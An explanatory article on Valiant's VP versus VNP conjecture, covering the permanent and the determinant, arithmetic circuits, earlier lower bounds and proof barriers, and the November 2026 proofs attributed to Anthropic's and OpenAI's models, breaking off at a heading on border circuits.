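# The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP by Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI model

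## The conjecture: permanents, determinants and arithmetic circuits

On November 23, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI published another proof a few hours later, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. AI models wrote both proofs, and each comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

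The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in plus and minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but every known method for the permanent becomes impractically slow at a few dozen rows. Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications can make the permanent similarly easy to compute. To state this precisely, he needed a model of computation that uses only arithmetic.

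### Arithmetic circuits

An arithmetic circuit builds a polynomial, such as x² + 3xy, from variables and constants. Each step adds or multiplies two of these inputs or earlier results, and the circuit's size is the number of steps.

A circuit for (x + y)⁴ can be drawn with x and y at the bottom of a page and a line from each into a box marked +. Two lines run from that box into a box marked × above it, which multiplies x + y by itself. Two more lines run from there into another × box at the top, which produces (x + y)⁴. The circuit has size 3. Multiplied out, the polynomial has five terms, x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² + 4xy³ + y⁴, but the circuit computes none of them separately. It is small because it uses intermediate results more than once. A formula, in the technical sense, is a circuit that may use each intermediate result only once, and the obvious formula, (x + y)(x + y)(x + y)(x + y), uses seven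 operations.

The constants may come from any field, meaning a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the fractions or the real numbers. The circuit itself cannot divide or branch, as Mahajan (2013) explains in *Algebraic Complexity Classes*. For example, it cannot switch to a different calculation when an intermediate value is zero. It can still subtract, by multiplying by the constant −1 and then adding. A circuit must also produce the right polynomial as a formal expression, so its output is correct whatever the values of the variables.

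Each circuit handles one size of input, so a fast method for all sizes is a sequence of circuits, one for each n. The circuit for n = 11 need not resemble the circuit for n = 10. Valiant (1982), in *Reducibility by Algebraic Projections*, described this as an important difference from the usual theory of computation, in which a single program must work at every size. A lower bound is a proof that every circuit for a given polynomial must have at least a certain size. Lower bounds are stronger and harder to prove in this setting because they must rule out even sequences of circuits that nobody could ever describe.

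### Two sums that differ only in sign

Let A be a matrix with n rows and n columns, and write a(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j. Pick one entry from each row so that no two picks share a column, and multiply the picked entries together. A permutation σ records the choice: σ(i) is the column used in row i. The permanent is the sum of the products over all possible choices:

perm(A) = Σ a(1, σ(1)) · a(2, σ(2)) · … · a(n, σ(n))

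The determinant is the same sum with a sign in front of each product:

det(A) = Σ sign(σ) · a(1, σ(1)) · a(2, σ(2)) · … · a(n, σ(n))

The sign is +1 if sorting the columns σ(1), …, σ(n) into increasing order takes an even number of swaps, and −1 if it takes an odd number.

In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), there are two ways to choose one entry from each row and column. Choosing 1 and 4 gives the product 4, and choosing 2 and 3 gives the product 6. The second product gets a minus sign in the determinant, so the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2, while the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10.

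Augustin-Louis Cauchy introduced the permanent in 1812 while developing the determinant, and mathematicians have long hoped to get one from the other. Lipton (2011), in *Valiant's Permanent Contributions*, recounts that George Pólya asked in 1913 whether one can flip the signs of some entries of a matrix so that the determinant of the new matrix equals the permanent of the old. This works with two rows. Changing the 2 in the example to −2 makes the determinant 4 + 6 = 10. Gábor Szegő proved that no such rule works in general. It already fails with three rows, where the determinant has six products, three with a plus sign and three with a minus. The three plus products together use each of the nine entries exactly once, as do the three minus products. The rule multiplies each entry by 1 or −1. It must preserve the sign of every plus product, so the nine factors multiply to 1. It must also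 reverse the sign of every minus product, so the same nine factors multiply to (−1)³ = −1, a contradiction.

Szegő's proof ruled out only Pólya's way of turning permanents into determinants. Another conversion, perhaps into a much larger determinant, might still succeed.

### What each one costs

A matrix with n rows gives n! products (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), too many to add up one by one even for moderate n. Gaussian elimination is a classical shortcut for the determinant. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can use this step to create zeros everywhere below the diagonal. Then only the product of the diagonal entries can be nonzero, and it equals the determinant. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), so the determinant is 1 × (−2) = −2. The number of operations grows roughly like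 n³.

The same step changes the permanent. The original matrix has permanent 10, but the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −2) has permanent −2. Elimination works for the determinant because terms cancel, and that cancellation depends on the minus signs in the determinant's formula.

Gaussian elimination is not yet an arithmetic circuit, because it divides by matrix entries and has to search for a non-zero entry to divide by. Mahajan describes Volker Strassen's general method from 1973 for removing divisions from a computation while keeping its size polynomial. Stuart Berkowitz later gave a direct method. It starts with the bottom right corner of the matrix and includes one more row and column at a time, updating a list of coefficients whose last member is, up to sign, the determinant of the part covered so far. For the example, the corner entry 4 gives the starting list 1, −4. Including the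 remaining entries 1, 2 and 3 gives the new coefficients −4 − 1 = −5 and 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so the list becomes 1, −5, −2, and its last member is the determinant. On larger matrices the updates are matrix products, which still use only sums and products of entries. Peter Bürgisser's survey *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) puts the size of the resulting circuit at about n⁴.

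The standard method for computing the permanent is a formula of Herbert Ryser's. For each non-empty set of columns, one adds up the entries of each row that lie in those columns and multiplies the n row sums together. The permanent is the sum of these products, each taken with a plus sign if the number of columns left out is even and a minus sign if it is odd. In the example, both columns together give (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, the first column alone gives 1 × 3 = 3, and the second alone gives 2 × 4 = 8, so the permanent is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10. Expanding (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) gives the two products that belong in the permanent, plus 1 × 3 and 2 × 4, which take both factors from one column and are removed by the two subtractions.

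Ryser's formula is far better than adding up n! products, but there are about 2ⁿ sets of columns, and each takes about n² operations:

| Rows n | Products in the definition, n! | Determinant by Berkowitz, about n⁴ | Permanent by Ryser, about n² × 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 160,000 | 420 million |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 810,000 | 970 billion |

Going from 30 rows to 31 adds about 14 percent to the work of computing the determinant and more than doubles the work of computing the permanent. A careful implementation saves a factor of n, and Lipton gives n × 2ⁿ as the best known complexity for the permanent, both for Ryser's formula and for a later one by David Glynn. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still puts the best known upper bound at about 2ⁿ.

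### VP and VNP

Nobody has found a small circuit for the permanent, but that does not prove that none exists. Valiant conjectured that none does, and he stated the conjecture in terms of two classes of polynomials, now called VP and VNP. The V honors him. His own terms were "p-computable" for VP and "p-definable" for VNP.

Both classes consist of families, which are infinite sequences f₁, f₂, f₃, … of polynomials. For example, fₙ could be the determinant of an n × n matrix whose entries are separate variables. A quantity is polynomially bounded if it is at most nᶜ + c for some constant c. A family belongs to VP if the number of variables, the degree and the smallest arithmetic circuit size of fₙ are all polynomially bounded. The determinant family is in VP because fₙ has n² variables and degree n, and Berkowitz's method gives circuits of size about n⁴.

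Without the condition on the degree, the definition would count some infeasible computations as efficient. Mahajan's example is repeated squaring. A circuit that starts with x and keeps squaring the result computes x raised to the power 2ⁿ after n multiplications. For x = 2 and n = 100, the value has more than 10³⁰ binary digits, which is more than any computer could store.

A family fₙ belongs to VNP if there is a family gₙ in VP such that

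fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e)

where x stands for the variables of fₙ, e stands for m extra variables, the sum runs over all 2ᵐ ways of setting each extra variable to 0 or 1, and m is polynomially bounded. Every single term of the sum is cheap, but there may be exponentially many terms. VP lies inside VNP, since one can take m = 0 and sum over nothing. In 1979 Valiant asked for gₙ to have small formulas, a stricter requirement than small circuits, and his 1982 paper includes a proof that both versions define the same class.

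To see that the permanent is in VNP, take n² extra variables e(i, j) and think of them as a grid of zeros and ones laid over the matrix, with a 1 marking each picked entry. The polynomial gₙ has to do two jobs. It must give zero for every grid that is not a legitimate choice, and for a legitimate one it must give the product of the picked entries. Mahajan writes out an explicit gₙ as a product of three parts:

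- for each row i, the sum e(i, 1) + … + e(i, n), which is zero if the row has no mark;
- for each pair of positions in the same row or the same column, one minus the product of their two marks, which is zero if both carry a mark;
- for each row i, the sum e(i, 1)·a(i, 1) + … + e(i, n)·a(i, n), which equals the picked entry if the row has exactly one mark.

With two rows there are 16 grids, and 14 of them make some factor zero. The other two contribute a(1, 1)·a(2, 2) and a(1, 2)·a(2, 1), which sum to the permanent. Most of the factors come from the roughly n³ pairs, so gₙ has size on the order of n³ and the family is in VP.

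The construction works because the permanent is an enormous sum whose terms are easy to recognize. Valiant explained the basic form of his definition in similar terms, saying that the polynomial may be intractable even though its coefficients are tractable. Most polynomials that arise naturally in combinatorics have coefficients of this kind, so VNP is a large class.

### Why one polynomial settles the matter

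Separating the classes requires a member of VNP that is not in VP. In his main theorem of 1979, Valiant identified a candidate that must lie outside VP if any member of VNP does.

The theorem compares polynomials using projections. One polynomial is a projection of another if it results from replacing each variable with a constant or a variable. For example, starting from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, setting x₂ = x₄ = 1 and renaming the other variables gives y₁ + y₂, while setting x₃ = 5 and x₄ = 1 gives y₁y₂ + 5. No projection of it equals y₁ + y₂ + y₃, because substitution cannot turn two terms into three. Relabeling the inputs of a circuit for the original polynomial gives a circuit of the same size for the projection.

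Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, meaning that every family in VNP is a projection of a permanent that is only polynomially larger. If the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, relabeling their inputs would give polynomial-size circuits for every family in VNP, and the two classes would coincide. If it has no such circuits, the classes differ, because the permanent itself is in VNP. VP ≠ VNP is therefore equivalent to the statement that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits. The two papers of November 2026 prove this statement by showing that the circuit size must be superpolynomial, which means that it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

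The proof of completeness represents a matrix as a network of n points, with an arrow from point i to point j labelled a(i, j). Picking one entry per row with no column repeated means choosing arrows so that exactly one leaves and one enters each point, which splits the points into closed loops. The permanent is the sum, over all such systems of loops, of the product of their labels. Given a family in VNP, Valiant's construction builds a network in which the systems of loops correspond to the settings of the extra variables, and the labels along the loops multiply to the right values of gₙ. The hard part is that an extra variable usually occurs at many places in gₙ, and the arrows at all these places have to correspond to the same value, 0 or 1. Small connecting pieces of network enforce this, with labels that make the contributions of all inconsistent systems cancel out. In the version that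 Bürgisser presents, one of these labels is 1/2.

Because the permanent is complete for VNP, the permanent plus one, which is clearly in VNP, must be a projection of some larger permanent. Valiant noted in 1982 that no direct proof of this was known, and that the same question about the determinant appeared to be open. He also observed that the known complete polynomials are as closely related as polynomials can be, since fixing some variables of one and renaming the rest produces any other.

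### The exception: characteristic 2

Some fields do not allow division by 2, so the fraction 1/2 has no meaning in them. The characteristic of a field is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, or zero if no number of them does. Fractions and real numbers have characteristic zero. The smallest field of characteristic 2 contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, and they add and multiply like even and odd numbers.

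In such a field Valiant's proof fails, and the theorem is false unless VP and VNP coincide there. Since 1 + 1 = 0, the numbers 1 and −1 are equal, so the minus signs in the determinant make no difference and it equals the permanent. In the example, the permanent 10 and the determinant −2 differ by 12, which is twice the product that changed sign and is therefore zero in characteristic 2. The permanent then has circuits of size about n⁴, like the determinant, and gives no information about whether VP and VNP differ.

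The conjecture still makes sense in characteristic 2, but it needs the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in place of the permanent. This polynomial keeps only the permanent's products whose arrows form a tour, a single loop that visits each of the n points once. With three points, two of the permanent's six products qualify, a(1, 2)·a(2, 3)·a(3, 1) and a(1, 3)·a(3, 2)·a(2, 1). For general n there are (n − 1)! tours. The determinant gives them all the same sign, so adding its signs changes at most the sign of the whole sum. There is therefore no easy signed version that equals the polynomial in characteristic 2 the way the determinant equals the permanent.

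The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is complete for VNP over every field, including those of characteristic 2. For a long time, hardly any other polynomial was known to have this property. *Testing Equivalence to the Hamiltonian Cycle Polynomial* (2026) recounts that a 2016 paper noted the shortage and proved that five more families of polynomials, all derived from graphs, are complete in characteristic 2. Each of the five proofs relies on the completeness of the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial.

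### Valiant's question and P versus NP

Valiant came to the permanent through a wider frustration with lower bounds. In an earlier paper from his years in Edinburgh, he described a lower bound as a property of the class of all algorithms for a problem, and remarked that because these classes are so rich "very little is yet understood about them". Lipton traces the theory of the permanent to Edinburgh too. Valiant wrote two papers there in 1977 on the difficulty of counting problems, and both appeared in journals in 1979. A third, *Completeness Classes in Algebra*, was presented at a conference that year and contains the algebraic theory. Mahajan describes the aim as understanding the core of reductions and completeness, which computer scientists had used to sort problems into classes of equal difficulty, by recreating them in a purely algebraic setting. Valiant's hypothesis was, in Mahajan's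 summary, that linear algebra, which includes the determinant, is essentially the only fast technique for computing polynomials of moderate degree.

Valiant modeled VP and VNP on the classes P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is the central open question of the field. In Valiant's version, circuits of polynomial size replace polynomial-time programs. The extra variables e represent a proposed solution, as the grid of marks did for the permanent, and gₙ checks it.

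The analogy between VNP and NP is imperfect, because a problem in NP requires only deciding whether at least one solution passes the check, whereas a sum over all e counts the solutions, or adds up their weights. VNP is therefore closer to #P, the class of problems that involve counting such solutions. The permanent shows how much this difference can matter. Let a(i, j) be 1 if worker i can do job j, and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. A fast algorithm can decide whether there is any way to do this, but counting the ways is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, as Valiant proved in another of his 1979 papers.

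According to Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Valiant suggested that an algebraic approach might make it easier to distinguish the determinant from the permanent. One reason is that an arithmetic circuit can use fewer tricks than an ordinary program. A program for the workers-and-jobs problem handles only zeros and ones, and may exploit special facts about them, such as that squaring them changes nothing. An arithmetic circuit has to compute the polynomial itself, so a proof that no small circuit exists has fewer possibilities to exclude. The drawback is that VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP.

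## What had been proved before, and why it stopped short

Before November 2026, nobody had proved a superpolynomial lower bound on general arithmetic circuits for the permanent or any other explicit polynomial. Most polynomials need enormous circuits, because there are far too many polynomials for small circuits to compute them all, but this argument does not identify a particular one. For explicit polynomials, the best lower bounds on general circuits were barely larger than the number of variables. Much stronger bounds existed for restricted kinds of circuit.

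### Counting solutions

The best lower bound known for general circuits dated from 1983. It was of order n log d for certain polynomials with n variables and degree d, and its proof combined a 1973 idea of Strassen's with a later one by Strassen and Walter Baur.

Strassen's idea was to count the solutions of equations. Suppose a circuit computes both x⁴ and y⁴. Over the complex numbers, the equations x⁴ = 1 and y⁴ = 1 have 4 × 4 = 16 common solutions. We can describe the same solutions with simpler equations if we introduce a new unknown w for the result of each multiplication and write w = u × v, where u and v are sums of earlier quantities. Each multiplication adds one quadratic equation, and additions need none. By Bézout's theorem, m quadratic equations have at most 2ᵐ isolated solutions, so the circuit needs at least four multiplications. Repeated squaring uses four, two for each power.

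This argument is strong only for circuits with many outputs, and the permanent is a single polynomial. Baur and Strassen showed how to turn any circuit for one polynomial into a circuit for all its partial derivatives, with at most three times as many multiplications. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a 2026 collection of proofs by one of the company's models, illustrates how the two results combine with the polynomial (x₁ᵈ + … + xₖᵈ)/d. Its partial derivatives are the powers x₁ᵈ⁻¹, …, xₖᵈ⁻¹, and setting each of them equal to 1 gives (d − 1)ᵏ solutions. If a circuit computes the polynomial with L multiplications, then 2³ᴸ is at least (d − 1)ᵏ, so L is at least k log₂(d − 1)/3.

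Bézout's theorem also limits the method. A system of k equations of degree d in k unknowns has at most dᵏ isolated solutions, and the logarithm of that number is k log d. Counting solutions this way therefore cannot give a bound above order n log d for any polynomial.

For the permanent, with n² variables and degree n, the ceiling is n² log n. For decades the only known bound was the elementary one of order n², which holds because a circuit must read every entry. The partial derivatives of the permanent are the permanents of the matrices left after deleting one row and one column. They are all zero on any matrix with two rows of zeros, and the count fails with so many common zeros. OpenAI's model replaced some entries with constants so that far fewer common zeros remained, and proved a bound of order n² log log n. *An n² log log n Lower Bound for Permanent Circuits with Valid Division* (Guo,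 2026) then reached n² log n with the help of a further OpenAI construction. The constant in that bound is so small that the bound exceeds the elementary n²/2 only when n is greater than 44 × 2⁵⁹⁸⁹⁵.

Somewhat better bounds were possible for formulas, which cannot reuse intermediate results. The classical bound for the permanent was of order n³. In 2026 both OpenAI's collection and *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, which Anthropic published, raised it to n⁴/log n. Both proofs pick about 2 log n entries in different rows and columns and expand the permanent in those entries. The coefficients are polynomials in the remaining entries, and on the order of n² of them are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation relates them. A formula that uses the picked entries t times can produce only about 4t independent coefficients, so t must be at least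 of order n². The matrix can be divided into about n²/(2 log n) such groups of entries, and adding up the uses across all groups gives the bound. The method cannot go much further, because polynomials in n² variables include at most n² independent ones.

### The permanent as a determinant

Other researchers studied a more general form of Pólya's question. The determinantal complexity of the permanent is the size of the smallest matrix whose determinant equals the permanent, where each entry may be a linear expression in the variables plus a constant.

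Bruno Grenet found a matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1 in 2011. His construction starts from a network with one point for each set of columns. An arrow leads from each set to every set that contains one more column j, and its label is a(i, j), where i is the size of the larger set. A route from the empty set to the set of all columns picks one entry from each row and never repeats a column, so the routes correspond to the products in the permanent. Grenet merged the first and last points, which turns every route into a loop, and added an arrow labelled 1 from each remaining point to itself. The loops formed from routes all have the same length, so the determinant gives their products the same sign. For two rows, the matrix has rows (0, a(1, 1), a(1, 2)), (a(2, 2), 1, 0) and (a(2, 1), 0, 1). Its determinant is the permanent with the sign reversed, and changing the signs in one row corrects this. *The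 determinantal complexity of the 4×4 permanent is 15* (2026) proved that Grenet's size is the smallest possible for four rows.

In the other direction, Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved in 2004 that the matrix's size m must be at least n²/2, by comparing the Hessians of the permanent and the determinant. The Hessian of a polynomial at a point is the table of its second partial derivatives, with one row and one column for each variable. The Hessian of the m × m determinant has rank (the number of independent rows) at most 2m at any matrix whose determinant is zero. Mignon and Ressayre found a matrix with permanent zero at which the Hessian of the permanent has the full rank n². Substituting linear expressions into a determinant cannot raise the rank of its Hessian, so n² is at most 2m.

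The Hessian of the permanent has only n² rows, so no choice of matrix could improve the n²/2 bound. *A Quadratic Lower Bound on Determinantal Complexity* (2026) notes that this bound is quadratic in the permanent's degree but no larger than its number of variables. According to *Conormal Lower Bounds for Determinantal Complexity* (2026), later work extended the result to every characteristic except 2, and to matrices whose determinants need only come arbitrarily close to the permanent, but the bound stayed quadratic for about two decades.

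An OpenAI preprint of September 2026 raised the lower bound to order n³. *Cubic lower bounds for the permanent in odd characteristic, for Pfaffian representations* (2026) explains the proof's two steps. The proof first restricts the permanent to a part of its input space where the partial derivatives have no common zero except the origin. It then shows that any polynomial of degree d in N variables with this property needs a determinant of size at least about Nd/11. Here N is of order n² and d is of order n. The new bound was still far below Grenet's upper bound of 2ⁿ − 1. J. M. Landsberg and Ressayre proved the one exponential lower bound in 2016, but it applies only to matrices that preserve enough of the permanent's symmetries.

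### Making circuits shallow

A different strategy was to simplify circuits before trying to bound their size. The depth of a circuit is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the output. In 1983 Valiant, Sven Skyum, Berkowitz and Charles Rackoff proved that every family in VP has polynomial-size circuits of depth about (log n)².

This result connects general circuits with determinants. Copying each intermediate result wherever the circuit uses it turns the circuit into a formula, and the size at most doubles with each level of depth. Every family in VP therefore has formulas of size n^(c log n) for some constant c. Valiant had shown that a formula of size u is a projection of a determinant of about that size (*Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, 2026). Proving that the determinantal complexity of the permanent exceeds n^(c log n) for every constant c would therefore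 have been enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, but the cubic bound was far below this.

If a single step may add or multiply any number of inputs, circuits can be much shallower still, although they become larger. Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay showed in 2008 that depth four is enough. Later improvements by others brought the circuit's size down to n^(c√d) for a polynomial of degree d. Roughly, the construction rewrites the polynomial as a sum of products of about √d factors, each of degree about √d, and then writes out every factor term by term. A polynomial of degree √d in n variables can have about n^√d terms. In 2013 Ankit Gupta, Pritish Kamath, Neeraj Kayal and Ramprasad Saptharishi reduced the depth to three, with circuits of similar size, over fields of characteristic zero.

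These theorems turned a question about all circuits into a question about very simple ones. To prove VP ≠ VNP, it was enough to show that depth-three circuits for the permanent must be larger than n^(c√n) for every constant c. Kayal and others proved lower bounds of the form n^(c√d) for a restricted type of depth-four circuit, but only for some fixed c. Similar bounds also hold for polynomials in VP, so the arguments did not separate hard polynomials from easy ones.

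Progress was slower without the extra restriction. *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022) recounts that the best lower bound for depth-three arithmetic circuits was not quite cubic until 2021. Researchers had proved strong bounds for constant-depth Boolean circuits, which are made of AND, OR and NOT gates, in the 1980s. In 2021, Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial lower bound for arithmetic circuits of every constant depth.

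Their hard polynomial is one entry of the product of d matrices, each n × n with its own variables. A circuit with at most Δ layers of multiplications needs size at least n^(d^ε) to compute it, where ε is a positive number that shrinks exponentially as Δ grows. The polynomial is a projection of a permanent of polynomial size, so the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits of constant depth either. The original proof required a field of zero or large characteristic, and *Low-depth algebraic circuit lower bounds over any field* (Forbes, 2025) extended the result to all fields.

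The proof first converts the circuit into a set-multilinear one, in which no term contains two variables from the same matrix. The conversion multiplies the size by a factor that grows roughly like dᵈ, which is tolerable only while d is at most about log n. The proof then divides the d matrices into two groups and arranges the polynomial's coefficients in a table, with rows for the choices of variables from one group and columns for the choices from the other. The table for the matrix product has a higher rank than small shallow circuits can produce.

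This theorem did not extend to general circuits for two reasons. First, since d is at most about log n and ε shrinks so quickly, the bound stops being superpolynomial once the depth reaches about log log log n, far below the (log n)² of Valiant and his coauthors. Second, general circuits can compute the theorem's hard polynomial in about dn³ operations by multiplying the matrices one after another, so a proof that the permanent lies outside VP has to use some property that this polynomial lacks.

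### Geometric complexity theory

In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed a program to separate the permanent from the determinant using the symmetries of the two polynomials. They hoped it would eventually resolve P versus NP, and Fortnow describes separating the two polynomials as its first target.

Mulmuley and Sohoni's conjecture concerns, for each size m, the set of polynomials obtained from the m × m determinant by replacing its entries with linear expressions, together with the limits of such polynomials. Taking limits can enlarge a set of polynomials. For example, x²y is not a combination of two cubes, but it is the limit, as ε approaches 0, of ((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε), which is a combination of two cubes for every nonzero ε. With the limits included, polynomial equations describe the set exactly, so the methods of algebraic geometry apply to it. The permanent has degree n,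 so it is first multiplied by a power of an extra variable to match the degree m of the set's members. The conjecture is that the resulting polynomial lies outside the set unless m is superpolynomial in n.

Linear changes of variables map the determinant's set to itself, and the permanent has a similar set. The polynomial functions on each set split into basic pieces called irreducible representations, each occurring a certain number of times. If the permanent belonged to the determinant's set, every representation would occur at least as often for the determinant as for the permanent, so a single representation that occurs more often for the permanent would prove a lower bound. In the simplest case, a representation occurs for the permanent and not at all for the determinant. Such a representation was later called an occurrence obstruction. Deciding whether a representation occurs looked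 easier than counting how often it does.

Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova proved in *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory* (2016) that occurrence obstructions cannot give a superpolynomial bound, because once m is at least n²⁵, every representation that occurs for the permanent also occurs for the determinant. In a note added to his survey *Permanent versus determinant, obstructions, and Kronecker coefficients* (2015), Bürgisser stressed that comparing how many times each representation occurs might still work. *On geometric complexity theory* (2019) gave small examples in which this comparison separates two sets that occurrence obstructions provably cannot. Nobody managed to do the same for the permanent at superpolynomial size, and the proofs of November 2026 used a different approach.

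### Limits on the methods themselves

Many of these bounds are proved using the rank of a matrix. For example, the coefficients of ax² + bxy + cy² can be arranged in a matrix with rows (a, b/2) and (b/2, c). If the polynomial is a multiple of the square of a linear expression, this matrix has rank at most 1. The matrix for xy has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), so its rank is 2. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so writing xy as a sum of multiples of squares takes at least two squares. Two are enough, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. In general, a rank method uses a linear rule to turn polynomials into matrices, chosen so that simple building blocks give matrices of low rank and the target polynomial gives a matrix of high rank.

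Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (2017) that all rank methods have limited power. One of their results concerns n × n × n arrays of numbers, where an array is simple if its entry at position (i, j, k) is a product uᵢvⱼwₖ. Writing most arrays as a sum of simple ones takes at least about n²/3 of them, but no rank method can prove that a particular array needs more than 8n. *More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019) showed that strong bounds for low-degree polynomials would not help either, because linear maps cannot turn them into useful bounds for higher degrees. These theorems apply to sums of simple pieces rather than to general circuits, so they did not rule out using a rank argument as part of a longer proof.

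An older obstacle comes from Boolean circuits. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that the known lower bounds for these circuits all relied on a similar kind of property. No function with small circuits has the property, a substantial fraction of all functions have it, and an efficient program can test for it from the function's complete table of values. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell apart from random ones. A natural proof against polynomial-size circuits would supply such a test. If they are right, natural proofs cannot show that a problem in NP lacks polynomial-size circuits.

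Two groups independently worked out an algebraic version in 2017: Forbes, Shpilka and Volk in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds*, and Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf in *Towards an algebraic natural proofs barrier via polynomial identity testing*. The list of a polynomial's coefficients replaces the table of values, and the test is itself a polynomial in those coefficients. In the example above, b² − 4ac is zero for every multiple of a square and equals 1 for xy. A proof is algebraically natural if its test has a circuit that is small relative to the number of coefficients. Rank methods are algebraically natural because a matrix has low rank exactly when certain determinants are zero, and determinants have small circuits. Forbes and colleagues found that the framework covers nearly all known techniques.

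The evidence for the algebraic barrier was weaker than for the Boolean one. The barrier would require that no nonzero test with a small circuit gives zero on every easy polynomial, and nobody had an algebraic counterpart of cryptography to support that assumption. Forbes and colleagues could confirm it only for tests from some restricted classes of circuit. Later evidence was mixed. Chatterjee, Kumar, Ramya and colleagues reported that efficient tests do exist for polynomials in VP with bounded coefficients. But in characteristic zero, no efficient test works for all of VNP if the permanent is exponentially hard. Whether one exists for all of VP remained open.

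An algebraically natural proof uses a test that almost all polynomials pass, because the test is itself a nonzero polynomial and so is nonzero almost everywhere. Diagonalization instead builds a single polynomial that differs from every polynomial small circuits can compute. Aaronson expects that both November 2026 proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier this way.

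## What the two papers prove

Both papers prove more than VP ≠ VNP, because each gives a specific function of n that the size of circuits for the n × n permanent must exceed.

Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, has the stronger bound. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports its central theorem: there is a positive constant c such that, for all large m, every arithmetic circuit for the permanent of an m × m matrix needs more than

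m^(c · (log m)^(1/3))

gates, meaning additions and multiplications. OpenAI's theorem puts the size of circuits for the n × n permanent at

exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4)))

or more. Here exp(x) means eˣ, and Ω stands for "at least some positive constant times" the expression that follows, for all large n. Neither statement specifies its constant.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on circuit size | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |
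| Polynomials and fields | Permanent, in every characteristic except 2; Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, over every field | Permanent, in every characteristic except 2 |
| Also holds for border circuits | Yes | Yes |

The first row gives Anthropic's bound in a different form, which Aaronson uses to compare the two results. To convert one form into the other, take logarithms to base 2, so that m = 2^(log m). Then

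m^(c · (log m)^(1/3)) = 2^(c · log m · (log m)^(1/3)) = 2^(c · (log m)^(4/3))

because the exponents 1 and 1/3 add up to 4/3. Fortnow writes the bound this way, with 2 as the base. Replacing 2 by e changes only the constant, which Ω leaves open anyway. In the same way, OpenAI's bound is n raised to a constant times (log n)^(1/4).

The theorems also go beyond VP ≠ VNP because their bounds hold "for all large m", meaning at every size beyond some point. VP ≠ VNP alone would allow the permanent to have small circuits at most sizes and be hard only at rare ones. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), which cites the new proofs, also distinguishes a separation alone from an explicit bound. One of its arguments derives VP ≠ VNP by fixing any degree d and ruling out circuits of size about n^d. Finer estimates then give an explicit bound for a particular family of polynomials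 built from graphs.

### Which fields, and which polynomial

VP and VNP depend on the field that supplies the circuit's constants, so VP ≠ VNP is a separate statement for each field. The same polynomial can take fewer operations to compute over one field than over another. Computing x² + y² normally takes three operations, two squarings and an addition. In characteristic 2 it takes only two, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² and the middle term is zero.

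A lower bound over the complex numbers also holds over the rational and real numbers, because a circuit with rational or real constants is also a circuit over the complex numbers. It does not automatically hold in characteristic 3, where a circuit can use the identity 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. A proof for every field therefore has to rule out shortcuts that exist only in particular characteristics.

Aaronson describes the lower bounds as working over all fields of characteristic other than 2. This is consistent with Anthropic's title, because he is describing the bounds for the permanent and the title is about the classes. In characteristic 2, the permanent is as easy as the determinant, so Anthropic's bound for it would be false for large n. For this case the paper proves the same lower bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which separates VP from VNP there too.

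Outside characteristic 2, the bounds for the two polynomials imply each other. Completeness makes the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial on N points a projection of a permanent with at most about Nᵏ rows, for some fixed k. A circuit for that permanent must then be at least as large as the smallest circuit for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. If m = Nᵏ, then log N = (log m)/k, and a bound of 2^(c · (log N)^(4/3)) for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial becomes

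2^(c · k^(−4/3) · (log m)^(4/3))

for the permanent. Only the constant has changed. For k = 3, it is smaller by a factor of about 4.3. The same calculation works in the other direction, and for any other complete polynomial.

This conversion would weaken an exponential bound from 2^N to 2^(m^(1/k)), which is still superpolynomial but much smaller than 2^m.

### Border circuits

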